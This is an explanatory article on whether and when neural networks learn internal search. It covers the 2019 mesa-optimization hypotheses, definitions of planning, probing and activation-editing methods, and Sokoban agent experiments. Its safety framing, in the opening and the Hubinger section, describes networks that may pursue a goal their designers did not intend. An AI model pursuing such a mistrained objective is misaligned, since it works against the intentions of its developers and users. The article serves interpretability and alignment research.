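# When neural networks learn to search: controlled experiments on training conditions

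## The question and the shape of the experiments

Learned search is a procedure that a neural network may acquire through training, in which it generates several possible courses of action, evaluates their outcomes and chooses among them. Chess engines and route planners have searched for decades because programmers wrote search algorithms into them. A neural network starts with random numbers for its internal settings, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. Good outputs don't show how the network produces them. A network that solves mazes may compare routes internally, or it may rely on stored answers and on shortcuts that happen to work for the mazes in its training data.

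Researchers train small networks on mazes, box-pushing puzzles, graphs and board games, changing one training condition at a time, and then examine the networks to find out which conditions lead them to learn to search. The answer matters for safety as well as skill, because a network that searches can find effective actions in situations its training never covered, and it may use them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

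### Search, plans, heuristics and memorised answers

One of these studies, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), includes a puzzle small enough to solve by hand. Five rules describe an animal named Alice. If she is a mammal, she is warm-blooded; if she is warm-blooded, she can shiver; if she is a mammal, she has fur; if she has fur, she sheds; if she is a bird, she is warm-blooded. Alice is a mammal, and the task is to name the first step of a proof that she can shiver. The rules form a graph, meaning a set of points joined by arrows:

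```
mammal → warm-blooded → can shiver
mammal → has fur → sheds
bird → warm-blooded
```

Two arrows leave "mammal", so the branching factor there (the number of options at a choice point) is two. Neither option is the goal, so a solver has to follow the arrows one step further to see which option leads to it. The puzzle therefore has a look-ahead of two. The study defines look-ahead as the length of the path to the goal or of the longest rival path, whichever is shorter, since a solver can also identify the right option by following the wrong path to its dead end.

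A network can name the right first step, "warm-blooded", without following any path. If this exact puzzle appeared in training, the network may have memorised the answer, and it will fail on a new set of rules. Or it may use a heuristic, a rule for choosing an action from surface features of the situation without working out the consequences. One such heuristic is "go to the point with the most incoming arrows", which works here only because birds are also warm-blooded. If we add the rules that cats have fur and dogs have fur, this heuristic leads to "has fur" instead, although the route from "mammal" to "can shiver" has not changed. A network that searches would follow both branches, find the one that reaches "can shiver", and answer correctly with or without the added rules.

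A plan is a sequence of future actions, such as going from "mammal" to "warm-blooded" to "can shiver". Having a plan does not require search. If each step has only one possible next step, a network can represent the whole sequence without comparing alternatives. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore call an agent a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. A network's internal state can also contain information about its later outputs without any planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could probably read many of its future outputs from its internal state, but the task requires no planning.

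Some researchers define planning by an agent's behaviour rather than its internal computation. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked how to describe a network that imitates a planning algorithm almost perfectly but contains no explicit model of its world. They chose to measure whether an agent copes with new situations, learns from little data and improves when it has more time to think. These properties are easier to measure than internal computation, but a sufficiently rich set of heuristics might also produce them, and much of the later dispute is about that possibility.

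### Networks and the ways of training them

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer combines a list of numbers using adjustable settings called parameters, then passes a new list to the next layer. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Depth is the number of layers in a forward pass, and width is the length of each layer's list. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the network's score.

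The experiments mainly use two kinds of neural network, transformers and recurrent networks. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or symbols for the squares of a maze. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position draw on information held at other positions. Within one forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A recurrent network feeds its internal state back into itself and applies the same parameters again, so it can repeat a computation step many times.

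Training also differs in the feedback it supplies. In next-token prediction, the network learns to predict the next token in a sequence, such as a description of a maze followed by a route through it. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment and receives rewards. Model-free reinforcement learning is a good place to look for learned search because it has no built-in planning procedure or model of how the environment responds, so any search inside the network comes from training.

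### The 2019 hypotheses

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), gave the question its present form. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but this effect doesn't make it an optimizer, because its inventor did the searching for a good design. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer. They worry that its objective may differ from the one used in training. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, a network rewarded for reaching doors may end up looking for red things.

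The paper's section "Conditions for mesa-optimization" proposes which tasks and training methods make such a network likely, but it contains no experiments. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in more advanced systems. They thought that producing it in the networks of 2019 would take an artificial setup, and that there was no precise definition to check the result against. The later maze and graph studies use artificial setups of this kind.

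The central prediction is that diverse, branching tasks favour search. Simple rules suffice for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, whereas the best programs for chess and Go in 2019 relied on hand-written search. A toy model makes the reasoning explicit. Suppose a task comes in N variants, each of which needs a completely different solution, and measure effort in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate solutions. Training has P bits to spend. It can tune the network directly, but must then spread the effort over all N variants. Alternatively it can spend f(x) bits on building a network that supplies x bits of search by itself whenever it faces a variant. Each variant then receives, in total,

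(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this sum largest. If each extra bit of search costs more to build than the last, that point comes where one more bit costs N bits of training effort, so more variants mean more search. Take a budget of 10,000 bits and, purely for illustration, a cost of x². With two variants the best network does one bit of search and gets about 5,000 bits of direct tuning per variant. With 100 variants it does 50 bits of search and gets 75 of tuning, a total of 125, against 100 for a network without search. With 200 variants the whole budget goes into search.

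Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are questionable. The most important one for mazes is that the variants have nothing in common. Real mazes share corridors, corners and dead ends, and a heuristic that exploits these features can work on thousands of mazes. More variety might therefore produce better heuristics but no search.

The paper's other hypotheses concern the training process and the network:

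- A preference for simple solutions favours search. A list of every turn in a long maze is a lengthy description, while a general maze-solving procedure is short. Strong enough pressure towards short descriptions could produce a general solver even if training contained a single maze.
- A penalty on running time works against search, because it rewards working out heuristics in advance.
- Search must be reachable. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, and half of a search algorithm may be no better than none. A network could thus be capable of executing a strategy that training never discovers.
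- Networks that can express a wide range of computations are more likely to search, and so are networks that can store intermediate results and return to them. Both points favour recurrent networks.
- Search that programmers build in reduces the need for the network to learn its own.

The hypotheses give conflicting expectations about how network size affects search. A larger network can express more algorithms, including search, but a smaller one is under more pressure to compress what it has learned. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the same text, separates the two effects more clearly, discussing the first as "algorithmic range" and the second as limited capacity, a source of simplicity. The 2019 paper therefore offers some support for finding either more or less search in larger networks.

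*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the simplicity argument. According to the essay, search uses computation and memory inefficiently, and gradient descent in modern systems works with a fixed amount of computation and without strong pressure for short descriptions. Under those conditions, the brevity of a search algorithm matters little. The two sides disagree about the relative strength of several pressures, which is hard to settle by argument alone.

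### Why search is hard to pin down in a transformer

To measure how often training produces search, researchers first need to decide what counts as search. Hubinger himself told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define". In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) considered the 2019 definition with transformers in mind and ended up more doubtful. Textbook search algorithms propose candidate solutions, score them and refine the set, but people often shrink the problem first. Someone planning a long journey, for example, knows it will involve a flight and a trip to the airport before comparing any routes. A network that worked this way might hold no list of candidate solutions for a researcher to find. Loosening the definition does not help much, because it would then include image classifiers, which narrow a vast range of possible pictures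 down to one label but do not seem to be the kind of process anyone was worried about.

Transformers add their own difficulties. Information only moves upward through the layers, so the number of layers strictly limits how many consecutive steps the network can take in one forward pass. Layers also do not normally share parameters, so a transformer that needs to evaluate positions at five different stages has to learn the evaluation five times. NicholasKees and janus thought transformers might use "a giant bag of heuristics" and nothing resembling search. But the limit on steps is less severe than it looks. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a mathematical construction in which each layer beyond the second doubles the distance over which the network can check, before a move, whether one point leads to another. This shows what a transformer can do, but trained models may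 do something rougher.

A follow-up essay, *searching for searching for search*, lists ten operations that a search might contain, including generating, eliminating, comparing and merging options. Its eventual definition of search is so broad that the essay calls it useless for finding search in a network. The essay also treats search and heuristics as the ends of a continuum, because a network with a limited number of steps has to use heuristics to approximate many search algorithms. An experimenter therefore has to test for a particular form of search, and a negative result rules out only that form.

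### How the experiments are built

NicholasKees and janus suggested training transformers on tasks that seem to require search, such as mazes and chess, and forming specific hypotheses about what should appear inside the network. Most of the experiments follow this approach. A program generates puzzles of a chosen size and difficulty, and the researcher keeps some out of training for testing. Because the program can generate an almost unlimited number of new puzzles, memorised answers help little on the test. The researcher then varies one condition and holds the others fixed.

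| Condition | What the researcher changes | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Task variety | The number of different puzzles, layouts or rule sets in training | Stored answers and narrow shortcuts stop working |
| Look-ahead | How many steps a solver must examine before the right first move is clear | Rules based on the immediate surroundings fail |
| Branching factor | The number of options at each choice point | There are more alternatives to compare |
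| Reward or supervision | Whether feedback covers only success or the final answer, or also the steps on the way | The network may have to discover the steps unaided |
| Network depth and width | The number of layers, and how much information each one carries | They limit how much the network can compute before it answers |
| Training length | The number of examples or updates | A strategy may appear only late |

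Changing exactly one condition is hard. In simple random graphs, most puzzles have a look-ahead of one or two, so researchers who want longer look-aheads have to construct them deliberately. Adding layers also adds parameters, which makes the effect of depth hard to separate from the effect of size. A recurrent network can avoid this problem, because repeating a layer adds steps of computation but no parameters. If the total amount of training stays the same, doubling the number of tasks halves the training on each. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) examines how training on some mathematical tasks carries over to others. Its main experiment combines five settings for the number of tasks with two network designs and three random seeds, for a total of 30 models. Nine more models serve as controls. Some train on sixteen tasks for twice as long, so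 that each task gets as much training as in the eight-task version, and others train without the tasks most closely related to the test.

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) kept an agent's world fixed and separately varied the numbers of topologies (how places connect), layouts and object assignments. The agent moved from a first set of tasks to a second, then returned to the first. Only a greater variety of topologies in the first set markedly improved its performance on return. Neither of these 2026 studies set out to detect search, but both give reason not to treat "more diverse training" as a single quantity.

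The random seed sets a network's starting parameters and other chance elements of training, and it can determine whether the network learns a task at all. A single successful run shows that a training setup can produce a network that solves the task, but estimating how often it does so requires repeated runs. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports large differences between seeds. Its experiments included 14 networks for each graph size, with the network's size fixed, and four for each network size, with the graphs fixed.

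After training, researchers test whether the network plans. They may give it larger puzzles than it saw in training, allow it extra computation before it acts, or examine its internal activity. To do the last, they train a simple model, called a probe, to read a plan from the activity, then alter the activity to see whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. An untrained network can serve as a control. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* applied its method for identifying a search algorithm to a network with random parameters and found no such algorithm, which makes it less likely that the one it identified in the trained networks was an artefact of the method.

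## How a trained network is shown to be searching

A network can choose the right move in several ways, and each test for search distinguishes between only some of them. A small maze shows the differences. Hashes are walls, S is the start, G is the goal, and the task is to choose the first move.

```
#########
#.......#
#.#####.#
#S....#G#
#########
```

The corridor to the right heads towards the goal but stops after four squares, one wall short of it. The way up leads to the goal in ten moves. Imagine four networks that all correctly choose "up":

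- The memoriser met this maze in training and has stored the route.
- The rule-follower goes up if the square above is free, and right if it is not.
- The dead-end filler closes every square that has only one open neighbour, leaving S and G alone, and repeats this until nothing changes. Four rounds close the corridor on the right, and the squares that remain form the route.
- The searcher extends a route in each direction, finds that the one to the right stops, and chooses the other.

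Only the searcher compares courses of action. The dead-end filler is hard to distinguish from a searcher because it can solve any maze without loops, even though it never has to choose between two routes.

### Behavioural tests

Behavioural tests rely only on what the network does. Guez and colleagues used three, the simplest being performance on new layouts. The memoriser fails this test, but the rule-follower may pass. If the program that generates the mazes tends to place the correct route above the start, "go up" will keep working on new mazes from the same program. Turning the maze upside down exposes the rule, because the square above S is now a wall and the rule-follower heads right into the dead end. The test depends on the researcher guessing which shortcuts to break.

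Guez and colleagues also trained agents on small sets of puzzles. They reasoned that the rules of chess are easier to learn than the right judgement of every position, so an agent that learns how moves work and computes the rest should need fewer examples. But a network's design can reduce the number of examples it needs too. A convolutional network applies the same parameters at every square of the board, so what it learns at one square carries over to the others whether or not it plans. Failure is also hard to interpret. Agents with very few training levels did worse even on those levels, which Guez and colleagues attributed to problems with exploration, since a larger set gives an agent a gentler path from easy levels to hard ones.

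Their remaining test gives the agent thinking steps, during which it receives the same observation again and its chosen action has no effect. Their main agents improved by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels when given up to ten of these steps at the start of a puzzle. A simpler recurrent network did not improve, so recurrence alone does not produce the gain. The memoriser and the rule-follower would gain nothing, because their answers are ready at once. The dead-end filler would gain, because it has closed only a quarter of the corridor after one round and needs four to reach the answer. Improvement with thinking time is therefore evidence that a network works towards its answer step by step, but not necessarily by search. The test also does not work on a network that starts afresh at every move, because such a network cannot carry anything over from the extra steps.

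A more specific version of the test compares the agent with a known search algorithm. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied an agent of the same design on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine many more positions on some levels than on others. If the agent searched in a similar way, it should also need more thinking steps on those levels. They found no such correlation. This is weak evidence against search, because an agent that searched but ranked positions differently from their version of A* could produce the same result.

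### Probes

For the maze, a researcher could train a probe to predict the direction in which the agent will later leave each square, or "never" if the agent will not pass through it. Bush and colleagues built probes of this kind for the future movements of a Sokoban agent and its boxes. The smaller ones read the activity at a single square and had 160 parameters, so they had little capacity to work out a route themselves. A large probe might solve the maze from the network's internal copy of the walls, and the researcher would then wrongly attribute the solution to the network.

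Baselines guard against this mistake. Bush and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw description of the board, where they did far worse. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a copy of the chess network with random parameters. These probes identified the square where a piece would land two moves later with 15% accuracy, compared with 92% for probes on the trained network. The choice of score also matters, because most squares never have a box pushed off them during a game, so a probe that always answers "never" is usually right. Bush and colleagues therefore used a score that gives each possible answer equal weight.

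If a probe can read the whole route while the agent is still at S, the network is probably not the rule-follower, which computes nothing about the far corner of the maze. A probe would be able to read the whole route in any of the other three networks.

A network's later output can be predictable from its internal activity without the network using that information as a plan, as the model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 shows. Ma and Rui (2026) found a less obvious case in *Where's the Plan?* They gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and trained probes to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest model of each of three families, the probes predicted this word clearly better from activity at the line break, before the second line had begun, than from activity one token later. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead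 did no better than guesses based on word frequency. The models seemed to have settled on a rhyme at the line break.

Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. In every other model, the replacement had almost no effect, and the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line. In those models, attention may have carried information from the rhyme word to the line break, but no later computation used it.

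### Definitions of plan and search

The 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues builds the difference between readable and used information into a definition. Let z_t be the network's internal state at time t, s_k a situation the agent may be in at a later time k, and a_k the action it takes there. Let m be a simple model, such as a linear probe. The network causally represents its plan if it meets two conditions:

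- Prediction: a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k), on average over later times k.
- Causality: when a researcher alters z_t, the agent's later actions change with it, so that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) still holds.

Suppose the agent in the maze is still at S, and s_k is the situation where it stands in the top left corner. The probe m should output "right". If a researcher changes the agent's internal state until the probe outputs "down", the agent should turn back when it reaches the corner. If it still goes right, its future actions can be read from its internal state, but the probe has not found the plan it follows.

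Their definition of search is stricter because it requires the network to explicitly represent competing plans and select the one with the highest predicted value. The plans may be fragments, and the evaluation may use heuristics or an incomplete model of the world. The memoriser, the dead-end filler and the searcher could all causally represent a plan, but only the searcher meets the definition of search. Bush and colleagues set an intermediate standard for planning, under which an agent must evaluate its plans but could do so by repairing a single plan until it works.

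The strict definition is hard to apply. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that their agent did not search, partly because they could not find a value attached to each plan. A probe of the whole board predicted the agent's estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but they thought the probe was probably counting, indirectly, the squares the agent would step on, and that number nearly determines the reward. Probes of single squares were less accurate and showed no sign of values for different plans.

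Language models call for a different definition, because their actions are words and the goal may be a particular word later in the sentence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets two conditions for an internal representation of a future token or concept t, given an input of n tokens:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so t is not simply the next token.
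- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that makes t fit.

For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to write "an" first. If an internal representation of "accountant" leads it to choose "an" over "a", the model meets both conditions. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may meet only one. It may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would probably have written "is" in any case, so it planned forward but not backward.

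In backward planning, the later step helps to bring about the earlier one. A causally represented plan can lack this dependence. If the memoriser stored each move of its route separately, its plan would be causally represented, but no move would depend on the goal. A model could meet both conditions without considering alternatives, for example if "accountant" were the only word it ever considered. Evidence of backward planning is therefore not by itself evidence of search.

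### Editing the internal activity

One way to test for causation is to push the network's activity in the direction that a probe has found. Let h be the activity at one square and p the probe's direction for "up", so that the probe's reading is the product h·p. Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to raise this reading to a chosen level α with the smallest possible change to the activity, which gives

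h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

If the reading is below α, it becomes α; otherwise it doesn't change. Choosing α is difficult because a small value may have no effect and a large one can make the agent act at random.

The results also depend on how researchers count successes. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the planned direction of a box, the agent followed the edit in 49% of cases. It tended not to follow edits that would have left a box stuck, so the researchers also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. This raised the figure to 82%. The second measure allows for edits that the agent has good reason not to follow, but it also gives the method three chances to succeed.

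An edit's success rate is hard to interpret without random edits as a baseline. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the agent's activity to send it the long way. Edits concerning the agent's own path succeeded at least 90% of the time, but edits of similar size in random directions also succeeded roughly 30% of the time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that switching off random features sometimes harmed a language model's performance, while amplifying random features did not improve it, so an edit that corrects a wrong answer is better evidence than one that spoils a right answer.

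The same study tested whether the model's "accountant" features led to "an" only because the two words are associated. It amplified these features while holding the model's other features fixed, so that they could affect the output only directly. Holding the others fixed made the effect much weaker, so most of the influence must have passed through intermediate steps, such as features that promote "a" or "an". A simple association between the words is therefore a poor explanation.

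Activation patching, which Ma and Rui used on the couplets, works without a probe. A researcher runs the network on a "clean" input and on a slightly different "corrupted" one, then repeats the clean run with one piece of activity copied from the corrupted run. In the maze, the corrupted version could lack the wall next to the goal, so that the corridor on the right would be the best route, at six moves instead of ten. If copying the activity at that distant wall square makes the network favour "right", information from five squares away affects its first move, whereas the same copying would have no effect on the rule-follower.

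The choice of corrupted input determines what patching can reveal. If the two mazes differed everywhere, much of the network's activity would differ too, and the result would show nothing specific about look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues used a weaker chess network to choose their inputs. They made small random changes to a position and kept those that strongly affected the strong network's preferred move but hardly affected the weak network's output. This filters out heuristics that both networks share, but it could also select for heuristics that only the strong network has learned.

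A failed edit does not prove that a plan is absent. When Ma and Rui patched attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer) in Gemma-3-27B one at a time, none had a measurable effect, but patching five of them together changed the rhyme in 46% of attempts. An edit may also fail because it targets the wrong part of the network. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that every method working on the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer, failed to locate planning but succeeded for factual recall. Methods that examine individual features and the routing of attention did find the planning. This limit is probably not general, since Ma and Rui redirected Gemma's rhymes by replacing the residual stream.

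In Sokoban, the 2024 probe for the agent's own movements predicted them fairly well, but edits based on it succeeded in only 21% of cases, even by the generous count. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then identified the individual channels that hold the plan, and editing those directly raised the figure to 53%. According to the paper's analysis, the older probes had also given weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. The 53% may understate the effect of the plan channels, because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

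A successful edit shows that the network uses a plan, but not how it arrived at the plan. An edit would also succeed on the memoriser, which stores its route, and on the dead-end filler. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, because they studied look-ahead along a single line of play and did not test whether the chess network compares several lines.

### Reconstructing the algorithm

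Researchers have to trace the steps of the computation to tell a network that fills dead ends from one that searches. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* does this for one graph puzzle at a time. The method starts at the last layer, changes each attention weight in turn, and marks those that matter for the answer. It then works through the other layers to find the operations those weights depend on. Next, it alters parts of the input, for instance by replacing one point's label with an unused one, to find out what information each operation uses. Finally, it links the operations into a chain from input to output.

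The study then compares these chains with a hypothesis called path-merging, in which the network joins short stretches of path into longer ones. A puzzle counts as explained only if, for every point on the path from start to goal, an unbroken sequence of merges carries information about that point from the first layer to the final output. The comparison covers 2,000 puzzles, 100 for each look-ahead.

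A network that had learned the task by a known shortcut would be a stricter control than the untrained network. The analysis also discards operations that are neither merges nor certain copying steps, and according to the study, other algorithms or heuristics may be at work on some puzzles. The procedure is also limited by the computation it requires, about 98,000 forward passes per puzzle for each input feature tested in a six-layer network with 128-token inputs.

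In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues instead read part of the algorithm from the network's parameters, which are the same for every input. They found some connections that extend routes and others through which rival routes suppress each other. When they cut the connections between two equally good routes in one level, both routes stayed active. The 2024 study had looked for this kind of competition but did not find it, probably because of the limits of its probes.

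Reconstruction can also show that a network solves a search problem by an unexpected method, which correct answers alone would not reveal. *Spectral Journey* (2025) shows that a transformer trained to find shortest paths relies on distances between its internal representations of the graph's edges. An earlier six-layer transformer, trained on paths through binary trees, had instead learned a procedure that repeats from layer to layer.

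### Behaviour or mechanism

Researchers disagree about whether such a difference matters. Guez and colleagues use their near-perfect imitator of a planning algorithm to defend a behavioural standard. They argue that definitions based on mechanism emphasise explicit look-ahead rather than the foresight it produces. This argument is strong for questions of capability, because if the imitator makes the same moves as a planner in every situation, it is just as useful and just as dangerous. A mechanistic standard may also recognise only algorithms researchers already know how to look for, as the revised verdict on the Sokoban agent illustrates.

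Bush and colleagues point out that some other mechanism might produce planning-like behaviour only in the environments that researchers happened to study. For example, the dead-end filler and the searcher reach the same answer in every maze without loops, so no behavioural test on such mazes could tell them apart. Removing the wall beside the goal leaves two routes and no dead ends. The searcher takes the shorter route, but the dead-end filler has nothing to close and no way to choose. A behavioural test could reveal this failure, but a researcher who understood the mechanism would know to try a maze with a loop.

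Understanding a mechanism can also suggest how to change a network's behaviour. After working out how their Sokoban agent extends its routes, Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the relevant connections by a factor of 1.4. The agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, then solved a 40 × 40 level.

Tests cannot cover every situation that matters, so the behavioural and internal standards can disagree, and internal evidence is valuable even to someone who cares only about behaviour. Internal evidence is also necessary for deciding whether a network is an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. But behavioural tests are easy enough to run on every network in a large experiment, whereas the 2025 Sokoban analysis examined one network closely and checked its main findings in four others. An experiment that compares dozens of networks under different training conditions usually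 has to rely on behaviour for most of them, so its conclusions about search depend heavily on how well its puzzles rule out shortcuts.

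## Sokoban agents trained on more levels, with more layers and more thinking time

Guez and colleagues used Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, as the main test in their 2019 study of model-free agents. They varied the network's design, the number of levels it trained on and its thinking time. Agents of their design became the standard subjects for later work on planning in Sokoban.

### Why Sokoban calls for foresight

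The player moves one square at a time and has to get every box onto a target. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there for good. Other mistakes take longer to show. In the small level below, hashes are walls, @ is the player, dollar signs are boxes and dots are targets.

```
##########
#####    #
#.. $ $ @#
#####    #
##########
```

The player can walk round the right-hand box and push the left-hand one two squares, onto the nearer target. If it then pushes the other box into the corridor, the level is lost, because the first box blocks the way to the remaining target and the player cannot push two boxes at once. It should have pushed the first box one square further before fetching the second. A rule such as "push each box to the nearest free target" fails here, although the pushes seem to make progress until the second box is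 in the corridor.

*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017) addressed this difficulty by building prediction into the agent. Before each move, the agent used a pretrained model of the game to simulate five steps ahead for every possible action. It solved 85% of levels, while a standard network without such a model stayed below 60% after a billion training steps. Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether a general-purpose network could do well without the built-in simulation.

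Random play almost never finishes a level, so both teams rewarded partial progress. In the 2019 version, an agent earns 10 points for finishing the level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step, and the episode ends after 120 steps. These partial rewards can mislead the agent. In the level above, it earns a point when the first box reaches the nearer target, but the necessary extra push loses one point and gains another.

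A program written by Weber and colleagues makes the levels by playing the game backwards. It carves a random floor plan out of solid wall, places the targets and the player, and puts a box on each target. It then tries sequences of moves in which the player pulls boxes instead of pushing them. It scores each resulting arrangement by multiplying the number of times the player switched between boxes by the total distance the boxes moved, and keeps the arrangement with the highest score. Reversing the moves solves the level, so a solution always exists.

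In *boxoban levels*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released large sets of Sokoban puzzles, all on a 10 × 10 grid with four boxes. The "unfiltered" set has 900,000 training levels and the "medium" set 450,000, while the "hard" set has 3,332 levels in total. A level counts as medium if a small network with no memory between moves failed it ten times. A larger network with memory also failed each hard level ten times. The labels therefore reflect difficulty for these two networks. Harder levels probably require looking further ahead, but the researchers did not directly control how far.

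### The network, step by step

The main agent uses a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a layer with a memory in the shape of a grid, so that each square of the board has its own stored numbers. DRC(D,N) has D of these layers and runs through them N times before every move:

1. Two ordinary convolutional layers turn the picture of the board into a 10 × 10 grid with 32 numbers per square.
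2. The first memory layer updates every square. It uses the encoded board, its own previous output and feedback from the top layer, and for each square it takes in only that square and its eight neighbours.
3. The result passes up through the other memory layers, each of which has its own parameters.
4. The whole stack runs again with the same parameters, until it has run N times.
5. A final part of the network reads the entire grid and produces a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. The memory carries over to the next move.

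If F is one run through the stack, x the encoded board and s the contents of the memory, then for N = 3 the update at move t is

s_t = F(F(F(s_{t−1}, x_t), x_t), x_t)

Within a layer, each stored number changes according to

new memory = f × old memory + i × candidate value

where the layer calculates f and i, both between 0 and 1, from its inputs. With f near 1 and i near 0, a square keeps what it has stored. With the values reversed, it overwrites it.

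DRC(3,3) makes nine layer updates per move. Each update draws on neighbouring squares, so information can travel roughly nine squares per move, and working out a longer route this way may take several moves. The layers also receive a summary of the whole board, which sped up early learning but made no difference to the final result. The design provides repeated computation and somewhere to keep intermediate results, two features that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour learned search, but it doesn't specify a search algorithm.

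Training makes the network more likely to choose actions that turn out better than its own estimate of future reward. Guez and colleagues ran 200 copies of the game in parallel to collect experience and usually trained five networks for each setting.

### How the designs compared

The table gives the percentage of unfiltered test levels that each design solved after 20 million and after a billion steps of training.

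| Design | Main feature | Parameters (millions) | 20 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Grid-shaped memory, repeated layers | 2.0 | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Many separate layers, no memory | 52.6 | 14% | 96% |
| Convolutional network | Fewer separate layers, no memory | 2.1 | 25% | 92% |
| Imagination-augmented agent | Built-in simulation, 15 steps ahead | 7.8 | 21% | 84% |
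| LSTM(3,3) | Memory without a grid | 2.2 | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Built-in tree of predicted states | 3.3 | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Built-in updating of values across the board | 0.06 | 12% | 56% |

Comparing DRC(3,3) with the LSTM best shows how much the grid matters. The LSTM has about as many parameters and also repeats three layers three times, but it squeezes the board into a single list of numbers. Its solve rate was 25 percentage points lower. Memory and repetition alone therefore don't explain the DRC's success, and much of its advantage comes from a grid layout that matches the puzzle.

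The convolutional network's 92% score weakens the case that Sokoban forces an agent to plan, because this network has no memory and computes each move afresh in a few layers. Guez and colleagues picked out the medium levels using a DRC(1,1) with its memory wiped before every move, and that network scored about 95%. Evidently, a network can solve most unfiltered levels with little computation per move, so a score of 99% is not by itself good evidence of search.

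All three designs with built-in planning scored lower than the plain convolutional network. This suggests that built-in planning is unnecessary in Sokoban, but the comparison is uneven. The value iteration network has about one thirtieth of the DRC's parameters. The imagination-augmented agent scored 84% here, compared with more than 90% in the original study, where it had a pre-trained model and unlimited new levels. On a simpler task, crossing a 32 × 32 grid with obstacles, the value iteration network learned fastest. After a million steps it solved 80% of the grids, compared with 30% for DRC(3,3) and 3% for a convolutional network. By ten million steps the DRC was slightly ahead, with 99% against 97%.

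Guez and colleagues compared three agents that each make nine layer updates per move, to separate the effect of more layers from that of more repetition. DRC(1,9), which repeats a single layer, did worse than DRC(3,3). DRC(9,1), which has nine different layers and no repetition within a move, learned slowly at first but eventually performed about as well as DRC(3,3). When the agents were trained on medium levels instead, DRC(9,1) did better than DRC(3,3), with 94% against 91.5%. It also solved 80% of the hard levels in less than 48 minutes. A hand-written tree search guided by a DRC(1,1) was more reliable on the hard levels, solving 94% of them, but it took ten hours.

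### The number of training levels

To test the effect of variety, Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1) on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 unfiltered levels, then tested every agent on the same unseen levels. With 10,000 training levels, DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on the test levels than on the training levels, while DRC(1,1)'s was 33.5 points lower. The larger network generalised better at every training set size, which is surprising if we expect larger networks to have more room to memorise. The results were very similar in Boxworld, a game about opening locked boxes in the right order.

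An agent trained on few levels sees each of them very often. A billion steps, with at most 120 per episode, make at least 8.3 million episodes, or about nine attempts per level with 900,000 levels and more than 8,000 with 1,000. Yet the agents trained on 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels, which Guez and colleagues attribute to the lack of a gradual progression from easy levels to hard ones. An agent can only memorise a solution after finding one, and with a small set it may never solve some levels, however often it tries.

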